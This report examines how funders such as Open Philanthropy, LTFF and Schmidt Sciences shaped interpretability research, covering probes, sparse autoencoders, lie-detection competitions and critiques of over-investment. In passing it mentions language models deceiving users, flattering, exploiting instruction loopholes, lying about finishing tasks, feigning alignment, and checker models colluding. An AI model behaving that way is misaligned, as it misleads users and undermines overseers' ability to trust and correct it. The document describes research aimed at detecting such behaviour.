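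Applicants had to state which of these problems they meant to solve. Staff warned against "hill-climbing", meaning making small changes to an existing method to improve its score on a standard test. Between otherwise equal proposals, they would choose the one that departed further from current techniques. This is an unusually direct attempt to change what researchers do. A student who already knows how to train sparse autoencoders can produce an improved version in a few months, while a new method may not work at all.

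Researchers who look for features with a more powerful probe can easily draw the wrong conclusion, because the probe may work out the answer on its own. For example, a probe trained to read the sum of two numbers from a model's activations might succeed by reading each number and adding them, even if the model never calculated the sum. The guide recommended checks for this problem, such as training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. If the probe can learn those too, it is flexible enough to find almost anything, and its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

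Open Philanthropy included the areas on toy models and benchmarks to give researchers more cases where they could check their answers. Its staff worried that too much work depended on the network that had learned modular addition, the clock arithmetic described at the start. So many people had tested their methods on it that those methods might suit that network and few others. Open Philanthropy offered to fund a wider collection, including small models that update probabilities as they read a sequence. Adam Shai of Simplex and his colleagues had shown that such models represent the probabilities in their activations, but nobody had explained how the models calculate them.

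One suggestion for benchmarks was to build networks that run a known algorithm and test whether an interpretability method can recover it. But such networks may be too tidy to be a good test. If the designers give each step of the algorithm its own component, a method can score well without separating several computations inside one component, which is the hard part of studying a real model.

Staff were most sceptical about new architectures. They wrote that the subject had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and admitted that they might not recognise a good proposal. An applicant would eventually have to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small open model, and test whether it was easier to interpret. Describing a component in words would not be enough, since a person can do that for any matrix multiplication.

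Two areas were further from ordinary interpretability. One, externalising reasoning, meant training a small model that is weak when it answers immediately but much stronger when it writes out its reasoning, so that people can read most of its thinking. The other, theory, included how real training differs from the idealised learner in singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Timaeus's research.

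Staff were happy to fund anything from "useful kludges" to new theories of how models work. A researcher could still propose a toy-model project of the rigorous, small-scale kind that Olah had favoured in 2021. But someone with a crude probe that reliably detected lies would now also have had a good chance of funding.

### Comparing a probe with a model that reads the text

A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to outperform. Under Open Philanthropy's rule for probe baselines, researchers with many labelled examples should use those same examples to fine-tune a copy of the model as a classifier, while those with few might instead prompt a model to judge the text, without extra training.

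Suppose a company wants to catch its chatbot telling deliberate lies. In an invented test, 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, and staff have time to check 200. Each detector selects the 200 answers it rates most suspicious.

| Detector | What it uses | Lies caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Second model, prompted | Text only | 60 |
| Probe, trained on labelled answers | Activations | 70 |
| Second model, fine-tuned on the same answers | Text only | 80 |
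| Probe and fine-tuned model together | Both | 90 |

The probe catches 70 and the prompted model catches 60, so a researcher who compared only these two could report a success for the probe. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers and the prompted model on none. When the prompted model is trained on the same answers, it outperforms the probe, catching 80.

Open Philanthropy did not rule out a probe that performs worse on its own, because it might still improve a combination. Here, ranking the answers by both scores catches 90 lies, so the probe must be detecting some that are not apparent from the text. If the combination had caught only 80, the company would have no reason to use the probe for accuracy.

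A company might still use the probe to save money. A probe works on activations the chatbot has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run, whereas a second model has to read every answer. A company with billions of answers could use the probe to check them all and send only the suspicious ones to the second model. A comparison of accuracy alone would not show this advantage.

Open Philanthropy also gave reasons why using activations might work better than having another model read the text in some settings. The model reading the text might be weaker than the one it is checking and miss a subtle flaw in code, or the two might be copies of the same model and collude. Open Philanthropy preferred probes that detect something about the model's own output, such as a false statement it is about to make, to probes that classify the text it has been given. It also wanted probes to work on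 kinds of lies not in their training examples, since a probe trained on false statements about geography may be useless when a model lies about whether it has finished a task.

Steering called for similar comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, the usual alternatives. Some researchers expect steering to need fewer examples, because changing a direction for truthfulness might affect the model's answers on every subject. Open Philanthropy invited applicants to test this. The evidence at the time was not encouraging, since prompting had performed best in *AxBench*.

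### What came out of the 2025 call

Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the call had helped raise technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The organisation made more than 200 such grants in 2025. He explained that better models had made safety experiments more practical, so the main shortage had shifted from promising research ideas to money and people.

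Berger's letter gives no separate total for the call or for interpretability. If Open Philanthropy spent the planned $40 million on the call that year, the call accounted for about a quarter of the $157 million. If it divided the $40 million equally among all 21 areas, the transparency group received about $13 million, nearly twice the total of the twelve interpretability grants counted earlier. The real figure could be much lower, because the adversarial areas had more stars, or much higher if staff spent more than planned.

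The few awards that can be connected to the call don't help much with this estimate. Good Ventures lists $1.1 million to Redwood Research for working with outside researchers on projects related to the call. Redwood had given up interpretability two years earlier, and the record doesn't include a research area. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, received two grants, according to a university notice reproduced on the grant-listing website Granted AI. The notice describes them as addressing the risk of misaligned AI, which was the purpose of the whole call.

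Christopher Potts's interpretability grant at Stanford may have come from the call. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* dates it to April 2025, the month the call closed. But unlike the Redwood record, the grant's description does not mention the call, so Open Philanthropy may have arranged the grant separately.

The call also led staff to simplify the approval process so that they could handle applications faster, and Berger reported that other teams were considering something similar. According to Coefficient Giving, by August 2026 a typical AI safety grant needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. Applicants get quicker answers, and one or two grantmakers' opinions about a method matter more when fewer people have to agree.

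Large invited grants can still exceed the budget of an entire call. In 2026 Mendel and his colleague Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, far more than Open Philanthropy had expected to spend across all 21 areas. Berger saw a danger in funders becoming too sure of their own plans and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". A call with 21 detailed sets of instructions could easily have that effect, though Open Philanthropy also accepted proposals that fitted none of them.

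### Eric Schmidt's earlier grants

Eric Schmidt helped pay for alignment research before Schmidt Sciences opened its interpretability programme. In December 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, in partnership with Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Interpretability was one of the suggested topics. OpenAI ran the programme, so an AI company was choosing which outside safety research to support with partly philanthropic money. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024.

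Schmidt Sciences then started a safety programme of its own. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it gave $10 million in 27 grants in 2025, an average of about $370,000. It concentrates on academic research, and its wider AI portfolio includes work meant to make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy's staff evidently saw the two funders' interests as overlapping, since they pointed applicants to Schmidt's safety call and recommended it in particular to anyone interested in estimating rare misbehaviour.

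Some of Schmidt Sciences' money has gone to organisations that Coefficient Giving also supports. One is FAR AI, an established group that gained another backer when Schmidt Sciences arrived as a large donor. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both funders, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among the principal supporters of the group, which received more than $30 million in commitments during 2025.

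### The 2026 interpretability pilot

Schmidt Sciences' interpretability programme offers $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists three directions: detecting deceptive behaviour in language models, steering models to be more truthful, and applying either kind of method. Proposals were due on 26 May 2026. Because the shortest projects last a year, the first complete results are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

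In *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, the funder argued that language models now often mislead their users, even on simple tasks with harmless prompts, and that supervised probing is "currently the best method" for detecting this. It said that examining a model's internals should be particularly helpful when nobody can easily check an answer, as with a technical analysis that would take an expert a week to repeat. Schmidt Sciences was also interested in training models to report their intentions and goals directly.

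Open Philanthropy had been more cautious a year earlier, when its staff knew of no case in which probes had proved useful for realistic oversight. The two judgements are compatible, since probing could be the best method available and still not be good enough to rely on. They may also reflect different tests. A probe can do very well on short statements that researchers have labelled true or false, then fail on the long, vague or partly true answers that real users receive.

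Granted AI summarises the programme's definition of deception as output that contradicts what the model internally represents as true. A model that recommends a faulty product is deceptive under this definition if it represents the fault and hides it, but not if it never learned about the fault. Examples are hard to collect because researchers must know what the model represents as true before they can label an answer deceptive. One way to find out is to ask the same question in a context with no incentive to mislead, and see whether the answer changes.

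According to the same summary, steering methods should outperform ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who wants a more truthful model can train it on truthful answers, so a more complicated method needs to offer some advantage, such as working with fewer examples or in situations that the training did not cover.

In a related contest, Schmidt Sciences, the National Deep Inference Fabric and Cadenza Labs paid teams to create harder tests for lie detectors. *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition* offered each selected team a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 for computing, and another $15,000 if its data met the agreed standard. The teams had to collect lies that language models had produced themselves and that were hard for existing detectors to recognise. With at most $27,000 in funding, one team could produce a test that many later probes would have to pass. Applications were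 due on 31 March, about eight weeks before the deadline for the main interpretability grants.

University grants offices sent the main call to people well outside the AI safety community. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) went to science faculty and researchers and advertised two online information sessions in April. Tel Aviv's notice covered engineering, the exact sciences, the humanities and the social sciences. A professor who didn't follow alignment research could therefore have learned from a university email that a million dollars was available for studying deception in language models. Publicizing the call this way is more likely to attract newcomers than inviting people grantmakers already know.

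Schmidt Sciences calls the programme a pilot, so a much larger investment may depend on whether the first projects make progress. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Schmidt Sciences will give about $20 million to AI safety in 2026. If a quarter of that went to the interpretability pilot, it would pay for between 5 and 16 projects. Even five projects at the maximum grant size would cost about two-thirds as much as Open Philanthropy's twelve interpretability grants.

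### Larger grants and computing power

The wider Science of Trustworthy AI programme, also from Schmidt Sciences, opened on 18 February 2026 and closed on 17 May, with decisions expected that summer. It offered grants of one to three years at two levels. According to Griffin (2026), grants of up to $1 million were meant for focused projects, and grants of $1 million to $5 million or more were meant for large teams from several disciplines.

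The programme covers much more than interpretability. *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* cites misbehaviour that deployed models already show, including flattery, deception and exploiting loopholes in their instructions. The funder argues that such behaviour can reach millions of users before anyone understands it, partly because the models' internal computations are hard to interpret. Researchers could address this concern by studying those computations, but also by designing better tests or training models differently.

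Applicants could request either money for computing or direct access to Schmidt Sciences' clusters, which include GPUs, large data stores and fast networks. For a university group that wants to study large models, access may be more useful than a slightly bigger grant. Access also makes the funder harder to replace, because a laboratory that designs its experiments around the funder's machines may have to rework those experiments when the award ends.

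Schmidt Sciences limits how much of a grant a university can spend on general costs such as buildings and administration. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a call for research on groups of interacting AI systems, sets the limit at 10 per cent for any project that Schmidt Sciences funds. If that is 10 per cent on top of the research costs, about $909,000 of a $1 million award goes to research. Without the limit, a university that normally adds 50 per cent would have about $667,000 for research. The policy leaves more money for students and computing, but a university that can't cover its general costs from elsewhere may be reluctant to accept the grant.

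## Whether the grants decided which methods were pursued

Chris Olah had studied circuits at a company before Open Philanthropy invited universities to study them, and company researchers were already testing probes when Schmidt Sciences offered money for better ones. If funders usually pick methods that are already being studied, their grants may have added researchers to those methods without changing which methods were available. The table compares eight cases.

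| Case | Year | Funder | Who named the method | Length of grant | Already prominent at a company laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretability call | 2021–22 | Open Philanthropy | Funder: circuits | About two years | Yes |
| Redwood Research | 2021–23 | Open Philanthropy | Left open; Redwood chose circuits | 18 months for the largest award | Yes |
| Stipends for newcomers | 2022–24 | LTFF | Applicants, often with a mentor | Usually under a year | Often |
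| Nora Belrose at EleutherAI | About 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Mostly left open | Four years | No, for concept erasure |
| Timaeus's first test | 2023 | Manifund donors | Applicants: singular learning theory | Six months | No |
| Upkeep of TransformerLens | 2023–25 | LTFF, Manifund donors | Applicant | Two months to a year | Yes, as a private tool at Anthropic |
| Technical safety call | 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Funder: 21 areas | Varied | Mostly |
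| Interpretability pilot | 2026 | Schmidt Sciences | Funder: detecting deception, steering | One to three years | Yes |

In the three calls, the funders named methods in advance, and company laboratories were already working on most of them. Concept erasure and singular learning theory, which companies were not known for, received money because researchers proposed them. The closest to an exception was Open Philanthropy's interest in estimating rare misbehaviour in the 2025 call, but its staff were adopting an idea that Wu and Hilton had already studied at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

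Naming a method in a call for proposals also had less effect than one might expect. None of the six interpretability grantees from the 2021 call was known mainly for work on circuits, whereas Redwood, which was free to study anything, chose circuits within months. Researchers' existing interests seem to predict their methods better than the wording of a call does.

### Which came first

If funders led the choice of methods, we would expect them to have funded a method before it became well known and before the number of papers on it grew. The dates below are approximate because funders don't publish every grant and researchers discuss ideas long before publishing them.

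| Method | First influential work | Earliest known philanthropic money for that method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Circuits articles by Olah's team at OpenAI, from March 2020 | Open Philanthropy's call, October 2021 | About a year and a half |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Cunningham and colleagues, then Anthropic, autumn 2023 | LTFF's stipend for Logan Smith, by October 2023 | Almost none |
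| Probes | Researchers at the University of Montreal, 2016 | LTFF's grant to Kaarel Hänni's team, about 2023 | Six or seven years |

On circuits, Open Philanthropy clearly followed, since Olah himself wrote its text.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to classify. LTFF had supported Smith and Hoagy Cunningham before either worked on the method, so charitable money helped produce one of the two founding results, but nobody at the fund had chosen it. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, a London company, had already tried sparse autoencoders on small models in December 2022.

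Academics developed probes years before safety funders took much interest. Olah's conditions for Open Philanthropy's 2021 call discouraged probing, but the call still led to an award for Yonatan Belinkov, who was known for it. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for probes that could monitor a model's behaviour. Research on probing continued throughout this large change in the funder's stated preference.

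Nobody has published separate paper counts for the three methods. The July 2026 dataset combines them. It contains 657 papers from 2025, which is more than half of its total for 2020 to 2025. The average for 2022 to 2024 was at most about 165 a year.

Open Philanthropy's large 2025 call can't explain much of that jump, because staff were still accepting applications in the spring and researchers need months to turn a new grant into a paper. Earlier funding is a more plausible cause, since people who received stipends or learned to use TransformerLens in 2023 could have been publishing regularly by 2025. But Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's release of trained ones also came before the jump, so the dates are consistent with either the earlier funding or the labs' work having caused it.

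### Google DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

The retreat from sparse autoencoders is a second test of whether grants decided what researchers pursued, because a company and a funder changed their minds about the method at about the same time. In a spring 2024 progress update, before the retreat, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

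In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the team was giving this research a lower priority. They had looked for a practical task on which sparse autoencoders should have an advantage, and chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. The detector had to work on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. The team expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to do this well because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

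They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested them on 3,850 prompts from a different mix of sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding sentence. The test set used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that were not in the training set.

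An ordinary linear probe, trained directly on the model's activations, was almost perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder had apparently lost some information the task required. But it helped the team find faults in the data. Harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well.

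One task would be a weak reason to leave a whole line of research, but Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later explained that he had also considered several other failed tests and the method's known flaws. In one of those tests, described in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, his MATS scholars Subhash and Josh found that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simpler methods even under difficult conditions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, later described an artificial test with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while still explaining about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.

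Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in sparse autoencoders. They still expected the method to help people explore puzzling behaviour, but wanted less "hill-climbing" on standard scores. Open Philanthropy had also warned that the field was overinvested in its call some weeks earlier, so the funder did not wait for the company's announcement.

The call probably did not cause the announcement either. Google DeepMind's experiments must have begun well before the call appeared, and both groups were reading the same discouraging papers. Smith and colleagues cited one of these, *AxBench*, which Atticus Geiger had co-written. Geiger, a philanthropic grantee, therefore helped to change a company's priorities, although he and his collaborators might well have written the paper without the grant.

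In December 2025 Nanda and his team made a more general case for what they called pragmatic interpretability. They wanted researchers to start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods first. They no longer aimed for full reverse engineering, which Olah had set as the long-term goal in 2021. Ten months earlier, Open Philanthropy's call had already required researchers to compare new methods with simple ones, so the funder adopted this requirement before the company formally stated it, though not before the company practiced it.

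### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Interpretability funders have not published the records needed to compare grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, but economists have made such comparisons in biomedicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it also runs targeted competitions, each offering roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject NIH had requested. Both effects faded after four to five years.

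Myers also estimated what it would take to get scientists to apply for funding outside their usual subject. He measured how similar each competition was to a scientist's earlier publications and examined who entered, accounting for the money available and the likely number of competitors. If many scientists pass up money for an unfamiliar topic, that implies they find changing topics burdensome.

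Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, concluded that getting scientists to change direction even slightly requires substantial expected funding. A change of one standard deviation required a fourfold increase. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the working paper, which put this at an extra $1 million a year. Scientists would expect about $4 million for a 30 per cent change in their research, and a change of that size is common in the data.

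An example in the online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* shows how small one standard deviation is. A scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next use monkeys to test a dengue vaccine or, slightly further from the original work, a vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus.

Familiarity with the topic mattered much more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that a competition's effect on a scientist in the top 1 per cent for similarity to its topic was about 100 times larger than on one at the 80th percentile. Most recipients in the 2021 interpretability call already had related methods, which fits this finding. The call's average award was about $690,000, far below $4 million.

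The dollar amounts probably don't apply to interpretability. Myers attributes part of the cost of switching topics to laboratory equipment, which often costs more than $100,000 per piece, and part to specialised knowledge. An interpretability researcher can move from probes to circuits with the same computer and models, and often the same software. Smith and Cunningham both changed topics within about two years on small stipends. A professor whose doctoral students are in the middle of their projects faces higher costs, though perhaps still lower than in biology.

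The estimate also depends on *expected* funding, which is the size of an award multiplied by the chance of winning it. A researcher with a one-in-four chance of $1 million expects $250,000. A funder can quadruple that by offering $4 million at the same odds or by promising the $1 million outright. If interpretability researchers also weigh awards by their odds of winning, a funder should be able to change a researcher's topic for less money with an invited grant than with an open competition, provided it can find someone willing to switch.

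Myers was surprised that almost no major science funder pays people just to change subject. LTFF did something close to this when it funded Nathaniel Monson for six months to move into alignment research. Such a grant pays for the switch itself, and a newcomer has fewer unfinished projects to abandon. Per dollar, LTFF's small stipends may therefore have influenced methods more than Open Philanthropy's awards to professors did.

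Myers found that targeted competitions may attract more productive scientists, which could more than repay the extra cost. An interpretability call for proposals might therefore be worthwhile because it finds good researchers, even if they keep using their old methods.

### Long grants to people and short grants to projects

The form of a grant can influence which methods researchers use, even when the grant doesn't specify a method. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biology research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds individual researchers for five years, tells them to take risks, and often renews their support. If it doesn't renew, it funds them for two more years. A standard National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant lasts three to five years, has more specific aims, and stops immediately if NIH doesn't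 renew it.

The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI chose between 1993 and 1995, tracking their work until 2006. Because HHMI picks people who are already successful, the economists compared these scientists with 393 NIH-funded winners of early-career prizes. MIT News reported that, in a 2009 draft of the study, the HHMI group had three times as many papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. The version published in 2011, which adjusted more carefully for differences between the groups, estimated that they had 96 per cent more. HHMI's scientists also explored newer subjects, judging by the keywords attached to their papers, and had more failures.

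The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the support's length from the effects of its generosity, its prestige or HHMI's skill at choosing people. In the draft, the advantage shrank when the economists compared the HHMI group with a different group, 92 scientists with an NIH award for highly promising projects. Those scientists had about as many papers in the top 5 per cent as the HHMI group, which was ahead only in the top 1 per cent, where it had 50 per cent more papers.

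Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered a national sample of academic researchers hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each would change their research strategy. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. Longer grants and larger grants both reduced the pressure to work fast. The grants were hypothetical, but randomising their features helps isolate the effect of length because it rules out the possibility that bolder scientists won longer grants.

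Belrose's four-year grant, which left her free to change methods, resembles HHMI's support more than most interpretability awards do. The typical LTFF recipient had less than a year of funding and no permanent job. If short stipends pushed people towards quick methods, funders affected the agenda without intending to.

The comparison with biology is limited here too, because HHMI's scientists had established laboratories and years of experience, while many LTFF recipients were still finding out whether they liked research. A four-year grant to a beginner might mostly fund work on the wrong project. Myers and Tham's result also suggests that extra time may not lead people without job security to take more risks, since they still need to impress their next employer. Timaeus took a large risk on a six-month budget, so short grants don't always rule out unusual methods.

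### The charge of over-investment

Several critics think interpretability has taken too much of the money, people and attention that go into AI safety. The evidence differs for each.

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, examined the usual arguments for how interpretability would prevent an AI disaster and found most of them weak. His main concern was the large number of junior researchers choosing interpretability projects. He did not want the research to stop, but he thought more of these researchers should work on AI governance and coordination between developers.

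One respondent replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, so demanding a practical purpose in advance would have ruled out much of the best science. The respondent agreed, however, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Segerie objected that this argument would protect almost any research from criticism, since supporters of any weak programme can promise unforeseen benefits.

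Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, criticized the standards of interpretability research in a series of posts in 2023. He wanted the research to give engineers tools that performed better than existing ones, and found few examples. He also thought safety researchers paid too little attention to related work elsewhere in machine learning. His criticism would apply at any level of funding. Open Philanthropy's 2025 requirement for strong comparisons and the Google DeepMind experiment both partly address it.

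Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the broadest criticism of mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which people understand better through overall patterns than by tracing each part. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so in their view an explanation short enough for a person to use would leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases that matter for safety.

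Hendrycks and Hiscott reviewed a decade of disappointing results. DeepMind researchers, for example, had spent months finding a group of components that performed one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they changed the task's format slightly, the explanation held up less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted the field's support to depend on its record rather than on the "sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

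Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind accepted some of the evidence but argued that a tool can be useful without recovering every true feature of a model. An approximate account may be enough, for example, to investigate whether a model is pretending to be aligned. The objection about compression is strongest against the goal of explaining a whole network and much weaker against a detector for one kind of behaviour.

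Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, which also reads and changes a model's activations but works with patterns spread over many neurons rather than trying to trace circuits. Under the broad definition of interpretability, they were proposing to move effort within the field. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he had a professional interest in the comparison, as Nanda's team had in theirs.

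Their claim about grantmakers is the easiest to check. They mention "millions of dollars" spent by companies and research institutes but give no figures for grants. Even on the broadest count, Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants over several years total about a ninth of what it committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 alone. The claim is more persuasive for LTFF, where interpretability's share of the money rose sharply and the managers became stricter about grant applications for mechanistic work.

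The July 2026 dataset gives a rough measure of attention. Its interpretability papers equalled about 20 per cent of its AI safety papers in 2021 and 17 per cent in 2025. The two groups of papers came from separate searches, so these figures are not exact shares, but they give no sign that interpretability has crowded out other published safety research. Whether 17 per cent is too much depends on how useful the work is, which the critics and their opponents dispute.

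The claim that grants drew people into interpretability has the weakest data behind it, although even defenders of the field often accept it. Alignment researchers who have debated the field's popularity say that, besides grants, it attracts people because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, seems less strange to academics than much other alignment research, and teaches skills that help people get well-paid jobs in machine learning. If these are the main reasons, cutting the grants would reduce the number of interpretability researchers by less than the critics might hope.

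### The influence of company laboratories

Companies can influence methods in ways that a small charity can't easily match. Their papers reach everyone in the field at once, as Olah's papers on circuits and Anthropic's on sparse autoencoders did. Google DeepMind's imitation of Anthropic's updates suggests that companies also adopt each other's habits.

A grant can pay outside researchers to study the models and autoencoders a company releases, but the company has already decided what to release. Finding the indirect-object circuit depended on OpenAI having published GPT-2 small, and Gemma Scope gave researchers a large collection of autoencoders they could not have afforded to train. EleutherAI's Pythia models are an important exception, because a non-profit made them and designed them for research on training.

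Jobs may matter even more to newcomers. Someone on a six-month stipend knows that a few companies employ many of the field's researchers, and learning the methods those teams publish is a sensible way to prepare. Some alignment researchers suspect that companies support interpretability mentoring partly because it produces useful engineers, while others doubt that this motive matters much. Either way, students have an incentive to copy their likely employers.

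The company explanation does not account for every method, though. Geiger's causal abstraction and Timaeus's use of singular learning theory came from universities and independent researchers, and both grew with philanthropic help. Companies also disagreed with one another, so outsiders had no single company agenda to follow. In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind retreated from sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years.

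Model diffing, or comparing two versions of a model to find out what changed, is a useful case because a funder and a company promoted it at different times. Olah listed the idea in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, but none of the six interpretability recipients became known for it. Smith and colleagues named it in March 2025 as one of the directions Google DeepMind would explore instead of sparse autoencoders. If many outside researchers now take it up, the reason will probably be the company's example rather than the funder's call.

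## Whether the grants decided who did the research

Even if company laboratories set most of the methods, grants may have determined who outside the companies got to use them. University researchers were studying the insides of language models years before Open Philanthropy asked anyone to look for circuits, but much of the later money for stipends and mentoring went to newcomers from outside those researchers' field.

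### Two communities with similar methods

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) is a history of the split by two researchers who had published in the older community. It traces that community to about 2016, when specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, began testing what their networks had learned about grammar. They trained probes, examined single neurons and later studied attention heads. In 2018 they started the BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular at their conferences.

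The newer community began by studying image models. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits articles to distinguish circuit analysis from most interpretability research on image models at the time, which produced saliency maps that highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. His approach was new to people who worked on images, but in 2021 his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that other researchers who studied language models were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

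The newcomers who followed Olah came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many thought advanced AI might endanger humanity and that understanding it would reduce the risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly posted their results on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or discussed them in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers did not know this community existed.

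The newcomers overlooked earlier research too. In his guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to the 2022 ROME paper from David Bau's group. The technique copies activations from one run of a model into another, and two other teams, one led by Atticus Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov praised a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on reading and controlling a model's activations, but complained that it ignored about five years of related research.

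Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by the lead authors' background and contacts. A paper led by someone who entered the field through AI safety counts as mechanistic even if it describes an ordinary probe. This suits a social history, but growth in the newer community may not involve any change of method.

### Money and the "mechanistic" label

By 2024 many language researchers were calling their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that money and social standing now give this older community a reason to adopt the newer one's name. They explain, partly as a joke, that "there is free pizza" at the student societies that discuss the subject, that students need advisers, and that funders need recipients.

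Saphra and Wiegreffe give little evidence about money. In one footnote, they report that charities linked to effective altruism have given out millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and they name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. They do not identify anyone who adopted the term to win a grant, or compare researchers who received grants with those who did not.

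Saphra and Wiegreffe have slightly more evidence about students. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, noticed that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe MATS, which relied on grants, as a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. Philanthropy may therefore have influenced professors indirectly, by paying for the early training of students who then asked to work on the subject.

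Open Philanthropy also funded the older community directly. Belinkov, one of the six academics funded under interpretability in the 2021 call, had helped found BlackboxNLP. Universities received about $3.5 million, or 48 per cent, of the $7.4 million in the twelve grants counted earlier. The proportion rises to about two-thirds if the six academics are included and each is assumed to have received an equal share of the 2021 call.

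Geiger's case fits the claim about the label better. In 2024, years after his first papers on causal abstraction, he helped organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability with Nanda and others. His grant that September funded course materials that used the same label. He and his colleagues argued for a stricter definition of "mechanistic", under which an explanation must follow the whole path from input to output. Most early mechanistic research would not meet that definition, so Geiger seems to have accepted the label while trying to narrow its meaning.

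LTFF's money went mostly to individuals, many of them entering from the safety community. In LTFF's later period, the median award naming interpretability was about $41,000, roughly one-seventeenth of the average award in the 2021 call. The difference in the number of people reached is smaller, because a professor's grant also supports students. Still, the stipends probably did more to change who worked in the field, because an established professor would usually have continued without the grant, while someone with no post and no savings might have taken another job.

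If language researchers changed their vocabulary more than their methods, some of the apparent growth in mechanistic interpretability is relabelling. Someone could test this by checking whether the term appears in each researcher's papers before or after their first grant, and how soon it appears in papers by similar researchers who never had one.

### Who advises the funders

Grantmakers often need help judging technical proposals. Campos and Schiff report that funders concerned with extreme AI risks struggle to hire and keep people with advanced machine learning skills, so they consult outside experts on narrow subjects. In the field's early years, universities had no established programmes in AI safety, so funders had few credentials by which to judge applicants. They supported people without the usual qualifications, and an adviser's opinion counts for more when an applicant has no degree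 or publications.

Open Philanthropy relied on Olah for the interpretability text of its 2021 call, and mainly on an outside technical adviser for the Leap Labs grant. It did not name the adviser in the grant record, so readers cannot tell whether that person worked for an AI company or already knew the founder. Some LTFF managers, including Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, were safety researchers themselves.

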